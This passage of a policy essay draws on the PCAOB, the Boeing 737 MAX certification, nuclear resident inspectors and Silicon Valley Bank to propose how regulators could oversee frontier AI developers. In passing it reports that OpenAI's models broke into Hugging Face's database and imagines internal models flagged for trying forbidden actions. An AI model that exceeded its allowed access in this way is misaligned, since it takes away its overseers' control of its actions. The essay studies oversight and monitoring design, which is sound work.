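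PCAOB inspectors can look up how a company should have valued its inventory and what evidence its auditor needed. No agreed rule fixes how many attempts a hacking test should allow or how much remaining risk is acceptable. But the PCAOB's main finding is only that an auditor signed without enough evidence, and an AI overseer could ask the same question, using the auditor's own written plan as the standard. It could check:

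- **Access.** The overseer can compare what the auditor requested with what the developer supplied. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the highest would rule out serious deception by the developer, which nobody can yet do. An auditor who saw mostly company summaries should not claim the second level.
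- **Working papers.** Another specialist should be able to get from the raw results to the conclusion using the file alone. The auditor should lock the file on the day it signs.
- **Conflicts of interest.** This covers other contracts, investments and any talks about jobs at the developer.
- **Reproducibility.** The overseer can score the original transcripts again, which removes the chance differences between two runs, and then repeat some tests on the saved copy of the model.
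- **Changes to the draft.** Developers should be able to correct factual mistakes, but a softened conclusion needs a recorded reason.

Like a compliance reviewer, the overseer should make clear that it has not judged whether the model is safe. It would also see where auditors' methods differ. If one auditor gives a model a single attempt at each task and another gives it 50, the overseer can make the better practice a standard, as the PCAOB does when it writes rules for the firms it inspects.

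The overseer should differ from the PCAOB in some ways. It needs the power to question the developer as well as its auditor, because it cannot repeat a test without the model. It could also afford to examine every audit. The PCAOB's total spending in 2025 came to about $450,000 for each audit it inspected. At ten times that rate, inspecting six audits would cost $27 million a year. Examining every audit would leave no list of targets to steal, but Wada also leaked which topics inspectors would focus on, so the overseer should choose those topics only after the auditor has locked its file.

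Withdrawing accreditation from one of perhaps four competent AI auditors would be as hard as closing one of the Big Four. The overseer would need lesser penalties that it could use in practice, such as barring named individuals or banning the firm from taking new clients for a year. The PCAOB publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality control only if the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months. This gives firms a good incentive to fix problems, but an AI developer may release three models in a year, so a three-month deadline would be more sensible.

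The PCAOB's recent troubles are also a reason to fund the overseer through a levy fixed by statute, so that an unfriendly government cannot shrink it through its annual budget. Every final report should give the number of deficiencies inspectors proposed and the number that remained after review. If the PCAOB had published those two figures in August 2026, outsiders would know whether EY's 5% was the inspectors' own result.

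## The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator that relied on the manufacturer's own staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking, and the FAA accepts their findings as if its own staff had made them. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, new flight-control software that the FAA had not properly understood kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

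### Why the FAA lets Boeing check Boeing

The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers for more than 50 years, and regulators abroad do the same. A manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft best, and the FAA has too few people to do all the work itself. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power* (2026), which defends the practice, counts roughly 400 certification engineers at the FAA and at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing.

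The FAA used to choose the engineers who acted on its behalf, and each had a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a program that lets large manufacturers choose and manage these engineers themselves. By the time of the MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 such authorized representatives, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them. It also put managers and advisers between them and the agency, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching the FAA's experts.

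The FAA meant to delegate only well-understood, low-risk work and to keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The committee takes this second figure from the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020). The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or one engineer for every 62 representatives. Those engineers also had to do the certification work that the FAA had not delegated.

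### What Boeing knew and what the FAA heard

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could lower the nose without pilot input. MCAS relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, so a fault in that sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

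Boeing had a strong reason to play MCAS down. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so one regulatory decision could cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The House committee's findings show how little of what Boeing learned about MCAS reached the agency:

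| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to react to MCAS in a simulator and calls the result "catastrophic" (federal guidance assumes four seconds) | Nobody hears of it, though at least four representatives come to know |
| June 2013 | Staff agree to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, to avoid a "greater certification and training impact"; a representative concurs | The committee found no evidence that the representative told the agency |
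| December 2015 | A representative asks whether one failed sensor could set off MCAS | Nobody hears of the question |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a more powerful MCAS; hours later Boeing asks to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual | The office responsible for training agrees, unaware of the change |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative worries about repeated activation; colleagues see no real breach of requirements | Nobody hears of the concern |
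| August 2017 | Boeing finds that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors doesn't work on most MAX aircraft; a representative agrees to a fix in 2020 | The agency learns of it after the first crash |

The FAA had at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the stronger version, told the committee's staff that he hadn't known it used one sensor, could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had failed to counter it. Some FAA test pilots knew about the stronger version from taking part in the flight tests, but they did not tell the other FAA offices.

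Most of this broke no rule, because representatives had no general duty to pass on their concerns. A panel of aviation authorities that the FAA convened after the crashes concluded that fully informed FAA specialists would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls. The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the report rests on Boeing's own emails, and the DOT Office of Inspector General reached similar conclusions in 2021. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation system did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough.

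### How pressure reached the representatives

In 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to mark the program's deadlines. Teal and the head of the program knew about the survey and told the committee's staff that undue pressure was not a significant problem.

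Most of the episodes in the table involved no recorded threat. A representative raised a doubt, colleagues explained it away, and the matter ended there because nobody had to tell the FAA. A Boeing representative depended on the company for salary, promotion and daily working life, while the auditor in Gujarat depended on the plant for the next year's business.

The old system had a stronger safeguard. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that the FAA's appointees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. Removing a representative was rare and slow, and in one case took more than three years. Enforcement actions by the FAA's aircraft certification office also fell by 90% between 2012 and 2019, as the agency moved toward counseling and training.

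### What changed after the crashes

The House investigation led to the bipartisan Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The Act requires the FAA to approve a manufacturer's new representatives, forbids managers from interfering with them, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. These provisions address almost every item in the table above.

New rules did not remove Boeing's influence, however. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, while the FAA was testing the corrected MAX, Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. Boeing had kept its own measurement of that reaction time to itself since 2012. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 remain open, including one to update the rule for new versions of old designs, such as the MAX, which is based on an aircraft the FAA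 first certified in 1967.

The FAA also took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. It stopped letting Boeing issue them for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. Officials tried to return the job to Boeing in August 2023, but View from the Wing reports that the inspector general found no objective criteria behind the attempt. The FAA had based its 787 decision on three inspections, and problems with the 737 were increasing.

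In January 2024 an improperly installed panel, called a door plug, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Nobody was seriously hurt. The FAA capped production of the MAX, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026). That October the Transportation Department's inspector general judged the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories "not effective". AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reports that the FAA was not using data to decide where to audit. Inspectors in Gujarat, by contrast, managed to target the most polluting plants even though they had little information about each one.

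Before returning the job to Boeing, the FAA ran a trial in which the two issued certificates in alternate weeks from September 2025. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" from both, and Boeing has issued all the certificates since July 20, 2026. The trial was a sensible way to decide whether to delegate, and much better than three inspections. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the two sets of weeks, and the announcement gives no figures. The trial also tested only whether finished aircraft matched their design, not whether Boeing's staff would be frank about a flaw in the design itself, which is what went wrong with MCAS.

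### Four forms of capture

The House committee blamed the crashes partly on regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favor the interests of the firms it oversees. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) distinguishes a broad sense of the term, covering any influence of special interests on government, from a narrow one, in which regulated firms manipulate the agency that is supposed to control them. Capture can happen in several ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

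George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A few firms with a lot to gain will organize and offer politicians money and votes, while each member of the public has too little at stake to resist.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) models an agency that learns something about a firm that the legislature doesn't know. The firm can reward the agency for keeping quiet. The reward can be a bribe, but it can also be a future job, a friendly relationship, or an absence of public criticism.

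*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, has a chapter on each of the other two forms. Nolan McCarty explains how an agency that regulates something very complex comes to depend on the firm's expertise. James Kwak describes a shared outlook, or "cultural capture", in which regulators adopt the industry's worldview because they admire its people or mix with them.

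Carpenter and Moss also require anyone alleging capture to give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and helped cause it. By that standard, MCAS is a doubtful case of capture, because Boeing kept facts from the FAA that an agency with no sympathy for Boeing might also have missed.

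The decisions the FAA made when it knew the facts are better evidence. On February 22, 2019, its Boeing office refused to let the company remove copper foil that protected the 787's wings from lightning. Boeing, which had already built about 40 sets of wings without the foil, appealed, and FAA managers reversed the refusal a week later. Managers also accepted the MAX's rudder cable design, although at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, had recommended against it because debris from a failing engine could damage the cable. Managers are entitled to overrule their experts, who can be wrong, but the committee found no persuasive rebuttal of the experts' concerns about the cable.

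The record supports the four forms to different degrees:

- **Dependence on expertise** has the strongest support. The FAA handed over the MCAS documents, had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft program and learned basic facts about the software only after people had died.
- **Shared outlook** has good support. In an FAA survey of its safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions, and many said senior leaders cared too much about industry's business goals. Only a quarter of the staff replied, though, and unhappy employees may have been keener to answer.
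- **Political pressure** has some. A 2012 law told the FAA to work with industry on certification. An FAA manager and a Boeing employee chaired the committee that followed, and the agency expanded delegation on its advice. All of this was lawful and public, which is how Stigler thought influence usually works.
- **Hope of a later job** has the least. Ali Bahrami, the FAA manager who co-chaired that committee, left for the manufacturers' trade association in 2013 and returned in 2017 as the FAA's head of aviation safety. He was therefore not at the agency when it certified the MAX, and the House committee's account of the FAA's oversight does not trace any decision to an official's career plans. Boeing's representatives had no need to hope for a job at Boeing, because they already had one.

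### Does the revolving door weaken enforcement?

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether the "revolving door" between a regulator and its industry leads to regulatory capture. An official who wants a job at a firm may go easy on it, or may work harder because firms want to hire people who know the rules and have a reputation for skill.

Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. On the whole, lawyers who later joined firms that defend such cases enforced the law more aggressively. Lawyers based in Washington were a partial exception, as there were some signs that they did favors for future employers. By contrast, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*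 (2018) that patent examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them.

The difference may lie in how much outsiders can see. Future employers can watch a lawyer win or lose in court, but few people read a patent examiner's file closely, so the examiner risks little by being lenient. Most inspections of AI developers would be confidential, which makes them more like patent examination. Publishing inspectors' findings, even with the sensitive parts removed, would let future employers see more of their work and give ambitious inspectors a reason to be thorough.

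### The small world of AI evaluators

AI experts often move between organizations, as those who wrote *Trust but Verify* later did. The dispute over such ties sharpened in September 2026. Outside evaluators, including some from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's database. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR responded that he joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no funding from frontier developers. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

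Critics also object to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and time and have put a lot of both into reducing risks from AI. They allege that evaluators share the movement's outlook, which could bias them in either direction. An evaluator who expects AI to be catastrophic may read ambiguous results as dangerous, but may also trust a developer whose safety staff come from the same circles. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies, but the critics' complaint is partly about the evaluators' ideas.

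AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to testing models. If regulators excluded everyone with ties to these developers, very few people could do the work. This is a strong argument for letting them run the tests, but a weaker one for letting them decide what the results mean, since a competent outsider can often follow a clear written case.

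It also doesn't justify letting people judge a company they have ties to. Suppose 100 people can run the hardest tests, and 70 of them have a close tie to one of six developers, spread evenly. Banning everyone with ties would leave 30 people, while barring people only from judging the developer they have ties to would leave about 88 for each company. The remaining risk is that a former OpenAI employee will be too hard on Anthropic, or too easy on it in the hope of a job there. A regulator can reduce that risk by putting people with different work histories on each team and publishing their ties.

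The FAA's experience suggests that evaluators' current ties to a company matter more than their past ones. A Boeing representative needed Boeing's approval for a raise, but a METR evaluator who used to work at Anthropic doesn't need Anthropic's. Former employees may still own shares in the developer, which are a current tie, so regulators should require evaluators to sell them.

### Rules that burden rivals

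Stigler also observed that industries use regulation to keep competitors out. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* makes a similar charge about AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers about powerful Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, just as those cheaper models threaten their business. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe thinks many of their safety concerns are genuine, but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, also sees a mix of real worry and "commercial anxiety".

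In a September 2026 paper, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, warned about regulatory capture and "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies because newcomers cannot afford to meet them (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The paper adds that industry's proposals focus on catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote it, used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, so the field's critics can also come from industry.

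A sound rule can still give large companies an advantage over smaller rivals. The inspection calendar proposed earlier costs about $28 million a year per developer, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 28% for one that takes in $100 million. Charging developers a levy in proportion to revenue would remove most of the difference. Exempting small companies would remove it too, but a small company can also release a dangerous model. A company's motive for supporting a rule is a reason to check more carefully which rivals the rule would burden and whether their models pose the risk it addresses.

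Who writes the rules matters too. A White House official told Curi that the top companies "need to come to a consensus on what they want". The FAA took a similar approach in 2012, when it let a Boeing employee co-chair the committee on how to certify aircraft. An AI regulator has to consult companies because they know the most, but it should publish their requests alongside the rules it adopts.

### What an AI regulator could copy, and what it could not

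An AI regulator would start out more dependent than the FAA. The FAA had decades of its own engineering experience and detailed written standards, and could refuse to let an aircraft fly. Nor does an AI regulator have a record of crashes to learn from. In the United States a developer's own testers are in roughly the position of Boeing's representatives, but without a formal duty to the government. The remedies below address each form of capture, though all have a price:

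| Form | Remedy | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Political pressure | Funding by a levy fixed in law; written, published reasons whenever managers overrule their experts | Some reasons would reveal dangerous details |
| Hope of a later job | A year's wait before joining a developer one has inspected | Fewer good applicants |
| Dependence on expertise | The regulator's own testers repeat part of the developer's work; a legal duty to report bad results | Salaries that compete with the developers' |
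| Shared outlook | Reviewers from fields such as aviation safety and computer security; a right to file a written dissent | Slower reviews while newcomers learn |

Laffont and Tirole's model suggests another remedy, giving the agency less discretion. If the law forbids a developer from internally using an AI model that fails a test, an official friendly to the developer can do little to help it. But fixed rules suit AI badly, because nobody yet knows which tests will matter in two years.

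Testers should have to report anything that a reasonable tester would expect to change the regulator's decision, and they should be able to contact the regulator without going through a manager. A list of reportable test results would be too narrow, since the FAA's representatives stayed silent about the 10-second result because no rule named it. The duty to report should apply again whenever the developer changes the model or its safeguards, because the FAA's training office approved a manual for a version of MCAS that Boeing had already replaced.

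A regulator could also adapt the trial with alternate weeks before it relies on a developer's testers. Three new models a year are too few to alternate, but each model has several dangerous capabilities to test. The regulator's staff could test a random half of them and reveal which half only after the developer had submitted all its results. If the results agreed over several models, the regulator could hand over more of the routine testing. It should keep the tests for new kinds of danger, because a developer's good record on familiar tests is weak evidence of how well it would test something new, as MCAS was.

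## Resident inspectors in nuclear plants and banks

The FAA relied on Boeing's employees to tell it about problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, has its own employees at every plant, and US bank regulators assign permanent teams to the largest banks. These regulators learn far more than they could from occasional visits, but both industries have had a disaster or near miss in which the regulator's staff saw warning signs and did not act in time.

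### Two inspectors at every plant

The NRC began stationing inspectors at plants in the late 1970s and extended the program after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Each site now has at least two resident inspectors, who may stay at one plant for up to seven years. Federal rules give them the same access to the site as regular employees. The operator must give them a free office, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

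On an ordinary day, a resident reads the control room logs, attends the managers' morning meeting, looks through newly reported faults and walks around part of the plant. They might also watch a repair or a pump test, sometimes at night or on a weekend. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to examine subjects such as welds and radiation protection.

Under the Reactor Oversight Process, which dates from 2000, the NRC gives each finding a color. For most reactor equipment, the color depends on how much the problem adds to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. Green means less than one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red anything higher. Operators also report statistics, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, that use the same colors. The worse the colors, the stronger the response:

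| Typical trigger | NRC response |
|---|---|
| Everything green | Routine inspections only |
| One or two whites | An extra inspection of the cause |
| One yellow, or three whites in the same area | A larger team inspection |
| One red, or several yellows | A long inspection of the whole plant, usually with formal commitments or orders |
| Unacceptable performance | The plant may not run |

Because the response is graded, operators know in advance what a bad finding will lead to. Leniency is also easier to spot, because an official who wants to treat a plant leniently usually has to defend a milder color, and the NRC publishes most of these colors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise the process and reduce its burden on operators, so the details may change.

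The industry also inspects itself. After Three Mile Island, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams, including staff from other plants, to inspect each plant for about two weeks roughly every two years. INPO keeps its ratings confidential but shares them with the utilities' chief executives, and the ratings affect insurance costs. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains that utilities cooperate because an accident at one plant would threaten them all. But INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect before the NRC shut it down in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. Rees concludes that peer pressure worked because the NRC could act when it failed.

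### What the inspectors at Davis-Besse could see

In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick, which was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, kept the cooling water in.

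The signs had accumulated for years. Boric acid kept clogging the air coolers in the reactor building. Filters on a radiation monitor normally lasted about a month, but they filled with fine rust so quickly that by late 2001 staff were changing them every other day. A photograph from the 2000 refueling showed rust-colored deposits running down the lid, and the company attached it to a fault report that the resident inspectors could read.

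The NRC's Lessons-Learned Task Force (2002) concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the operator for putting production ahead of safety, and the NRC for failing to put together what its staff knew and to follow up on similar leaks elsewhere. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, added in 2004 that the NRC gave Davis-Besse less scrutiny because it considered the plant a good performer. The graded response has this weakness because a plant stays green when inspectors overlook a problem, and green plants get the fewest inspections.

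The NRC also could have acted before anyone knew about the hole. In 2001, after other plants found cracked nozzles, it asked plants at high risk to check theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse wanted to wait for its next refueling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but managers agreed to let it run until February 16, 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that the wish to limit the company's losses had strongly influenced this decision. The inspector general also criticized the agency for, in effect, demanding proof of danger before closing a plant, when its rules allowed it to close one if it lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe.

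The NRC later fined the operator $5.45 million, about 1% of the roughly $600 million the company spent on repairs and replacement power.

### Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings

Supervisors of large banks rely mostly on a steady flow of information. Each bank sends them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. They also meet its managers regularly, question the managers' decisions and choose a few subjects each year for closer examination. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another federal regulator, keeps examiners in the banks' offices, while British supervisors work mostly from their own offices.

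Silicon Valley Bank was not one of those eight, but it had a dedicated Federal Reserve team from 2021. The bank had invested customers' deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on the morning of March 10.

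The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (April 2023) is unusually critical of the Fed itself. In November 2021, examiners reported six weaknesses in the bank's planning for a run on deposits, and in May 2022 they reported three more in its board oversight, risk management and internal audit. That August they rated its governance deficient and began work on an enforcement agreement, but had not finished it when the bank failed. By then the bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

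The supervisors did miss some things, mainly how serious the bank's combined problems had become. The bank had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it changed the assumptions in its interest-rate model, which reduced the reported risk without changing the bonds it held. An AI developer could similarly reduce the reported risk by changing how it scores a hacking test when an AI model is about to cross the limit.

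But the review also cites delay as a cause. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. At Davis-Besse, officials had also waited for more proof than the rules required.

The deterrence condition from earlier assumes that a penalty follows every violation that inspectors find. Let e be the chance that officials act on a finding soon enough to matter. A developer will then comply when

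p × d × e × F ≥ b.

In the earlier example (b = $300 million, F = $1.5 billion, d = 0.5), officials would have to act on 40% of findings to deter the developer, even if inspectors came every period. A resident inspector who caught 90% of violations would lower that to 22%. If officials acted on only 10% of findings, no amount of inspection would deter the developer.

### How examiners behave

Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered American banks on a schedule set in advance, which offers a rare chance to compare inspectors. Both use the same rules and rating scale, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then reversed some of the federal downgrades. In states with more lenient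 examiners, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government's crisis aid.

The four economists found no sign that state examiners were trying to get jobs at banks. This fits the Boeing case, where hope of a later job was the form of capture with the least evidence. The state examiners seem to have given more weight to the local economy, and some state agencies had fewer resources. The examiners' apparent concern for the local economy is an argument against leaving AI supervision entirely to officials whose state depends heavily on AI companies for taxes and jobs.

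Closer supervision seems to make banks safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares banks of similar size that got different amounts of attention from supervisors. Each regional Federal Reserve Bank pays most attention to the largest banks in its own district, so a bank gets more attention if its district has few big banks. The banks that got more attention made safer loans and had steadier profits, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

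Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied the reverse case. In 1983 a regulator of savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff left rather than move. Associations in that region then took more risks than those elsewhere, and more of them failed. Neither study shows whether supervisors need to work inside the bank, because both measure how much supervision banks get, not where the supervisors work.

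### The case for permanent supervisors at AI companies

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Peter Wills argues in detail that regulators should supervise developers as they supervise banks. Supervisors would choose what to examine, which would make them harder to evade than a fixed checklist. They would also have the power to delay a model's deployment, require changes to it or reverse it.

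The main argument for permanent supervision is speed. Under the calendar proposed earlier, surprise visits would come about every seven and a half months on average, while a resident inspector could read about a failure the next morning. A resident would also be there during development and internal use, when there is no launch to prompt a visit. A team assigned to one company can learn how that company's systems fit together. With only six companies, this is affordable. If each person costs $500,000 a year, a team of eight costs $4 million, half of the calendar's budget for surprise visits to one developer.

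Supervisors of AI developers may not need an office on site, because most of the evidence is digital, whereas a nuclear inspector has to see and smell the plant. The best reasons for having one are that some material, such as unreleased weights, should not leave the building, and that employees may say things in person that they would not put in writing.

Companies can easily block that informal contact. Apollo Research is one of the outside groups assessing OpenAI. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Even so, a worried engineer has more reason to stay silent there than at a nuclear plant, where an inspector can talk to anyone.

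The idea has support from inside the industry. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access and asked governments to require the same of its rivals, citing bank supervision as a precedent (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people from METR received office space, company hardware and access to internal tools in October.

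Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and that the comparison with banks counts against Anthropic because large banks get bigger teams and rotating staff (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, 2026). He is right about the numbers, and the team at Anthropic also lacks legal powers. It can publish its findings but cannot order the company to do anything, and Anthropic could end the arrangement because no law requires it.

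### What California asked for and what came back

California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, gave a state agency until November 16 to report on several possible changes to the law. One would require large frontier developers to host periodic on-site audits by independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the state designates to assess AI developers.

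The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on the day of the deadline and proposed continuous oversight instead of periodic audits. Independent bodies would test and verify companies' work at every stage of training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would license these bodies and receive their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

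Neither the governor's list of main proposals nor the longer list in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* includes a requirement that verifiers have offices on site. Access matters more than offices, and Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that verifiers would have full access to the people and information they need. A bill should define "full access", because OpenAI also describes its assessors' access as deep.

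CalMatters adds that the state would consider assigning verifiers to companies itself. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. That pressure would be stronger for someone working in the company's building every day. The recommendations have no legal force, and the legislature returns on December 7.

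### An ordinary week

Suppose the regulator has two residents at a developer and six analysts in its own office who can read the developer's logs. A quiet week for the residents might go like this:

- **Monday.** Over the weekend, the company's monitoring flagged 40 sessions in which an internal model may have tried something forbidden, and staff closed 38 as harmless. One resident picks five of the 38 at random and reads the full transcripts.
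- **Tuesday.** The other resident compares the list of people who can reach the model weights with last week's. It has two new names, so she asks for the approvals.
- **Wednesday.** At the launch meeting for a new model, a manager proposes cutting a hacking test from ten attempts per task to three. The residents do not argue, because the decision is the company's. They record who proposed the cut and why, and speak to the testers that afternoon.
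- **Thursday.** They watch part of the test and check that the testers are using the same version of the model that staff will get.
- **Friday.** They go through the deadlines on earlier findings, write to the regulator and keep an hour free for any employee who wants to talk.

They should also come in one evening without telling anyone, as the NRC's inspectors do.

The residents at Davis-Besse had similar routines but still missed the problem, because each sign seemed minor by itself. The analysts should therefore track how the numbers change over months. If staff spent ten minutes on each alert in March and two in June, the monitoring may be failing even if every alert is closed on time. The regulator should also assign someone to compare developers, since a pattern that seems normal at one company may look odd beside the other five.

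### Keeping residents independent

Residents know the company best, but working alongside its staff every day can make them less willing to criticize it. Wills lists protections that bank regulators use or have considered, including rotation at least every five years, a waiting period before a supervisor can join a supervised firm, and reviews by outsiders. AI developers change faster than banks, so two years at one company may be long enough. If the regulator replaced one of the two residents each year, the other would still know what the company promised the year before.

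When resident inspectors work in pairs, it is harder for one who is friendly with the company to ignore a problem. If each inspector independently had a one in ten chance of overlooking a given problem, both would overlook it one time in a hundred. But two people who share an office and a technical background will tend to make the same mistakes, so they should come from different fields. Each should also be able to report to the regulator without the other's agreement.

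The most valuable protection is a second team that has never met the company's staff. It could come twice a year, inspect an area of its choice and reach its own conclusions before reading the residents' notes. The regulator could then use the overlap between the two teams' findings to estimate how much the residents miss, as with the two inspection teams described earlier. State bank examiners tended to undo some of the federal examiners' rating downgrades, which suggests that residents should not be able to soften the second team's findings without new evidence.

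Second teams cost money and take specialists away from other work. The company would also have to explain its systems again, but this is useful because residents may have stopped asking the questions a newcomer would ask.

### Making findings count

An AI regulator cannot copy the NRC's colors directly, because nobody can calculate how much a skipped test adds to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. It could instead grade a finding by how many safeguards still stood between the failure and serious harm:

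| Grade | Example | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | A test report lacks a date | Correction within 30 days |
| White | The company cut short a promised test, but the model runs only in a closed environment | An extra inspection, and no wider use until the test is complete |
| Yellow | Nobody read the alerts about a widely used internal model for a month | A wider inspection, and no new models for staff until the company fixes the monitoring |
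| Red | One employee can copy the weights alone | No use of that model until the second team confirms the repair |

The second team should assign the grade, since the residents have to get along with the company the next day.

Silicon Valley Bank's 31 findings suggest that a finding should move up one grade each time the company misses a deadline to fix it. With 30-day deadlines, an ignored white finding would become red after 60 days. Clerical errors should stop at white, because a missing date does not justify shutting down a model. With a six-month deadline, the bank's unresolved weaknesses from November 2021 would have moved up in May 2022, before most of that year's rise in interest rates. Pressure from regulators then could not have undone the bank's bond purchases, but May 2022 would have been a better time to raise capital than March 2023.

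Automatic responses will sometimes be wrong, and mistakes can be expensive. A complete two-week shutdown of a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would delay about $1.9 billion of sales. Most of the responses in the table cost less because they restrict one model or its use by staff. A company should be able to appeal a restriction, which would stay in place during the appeal.

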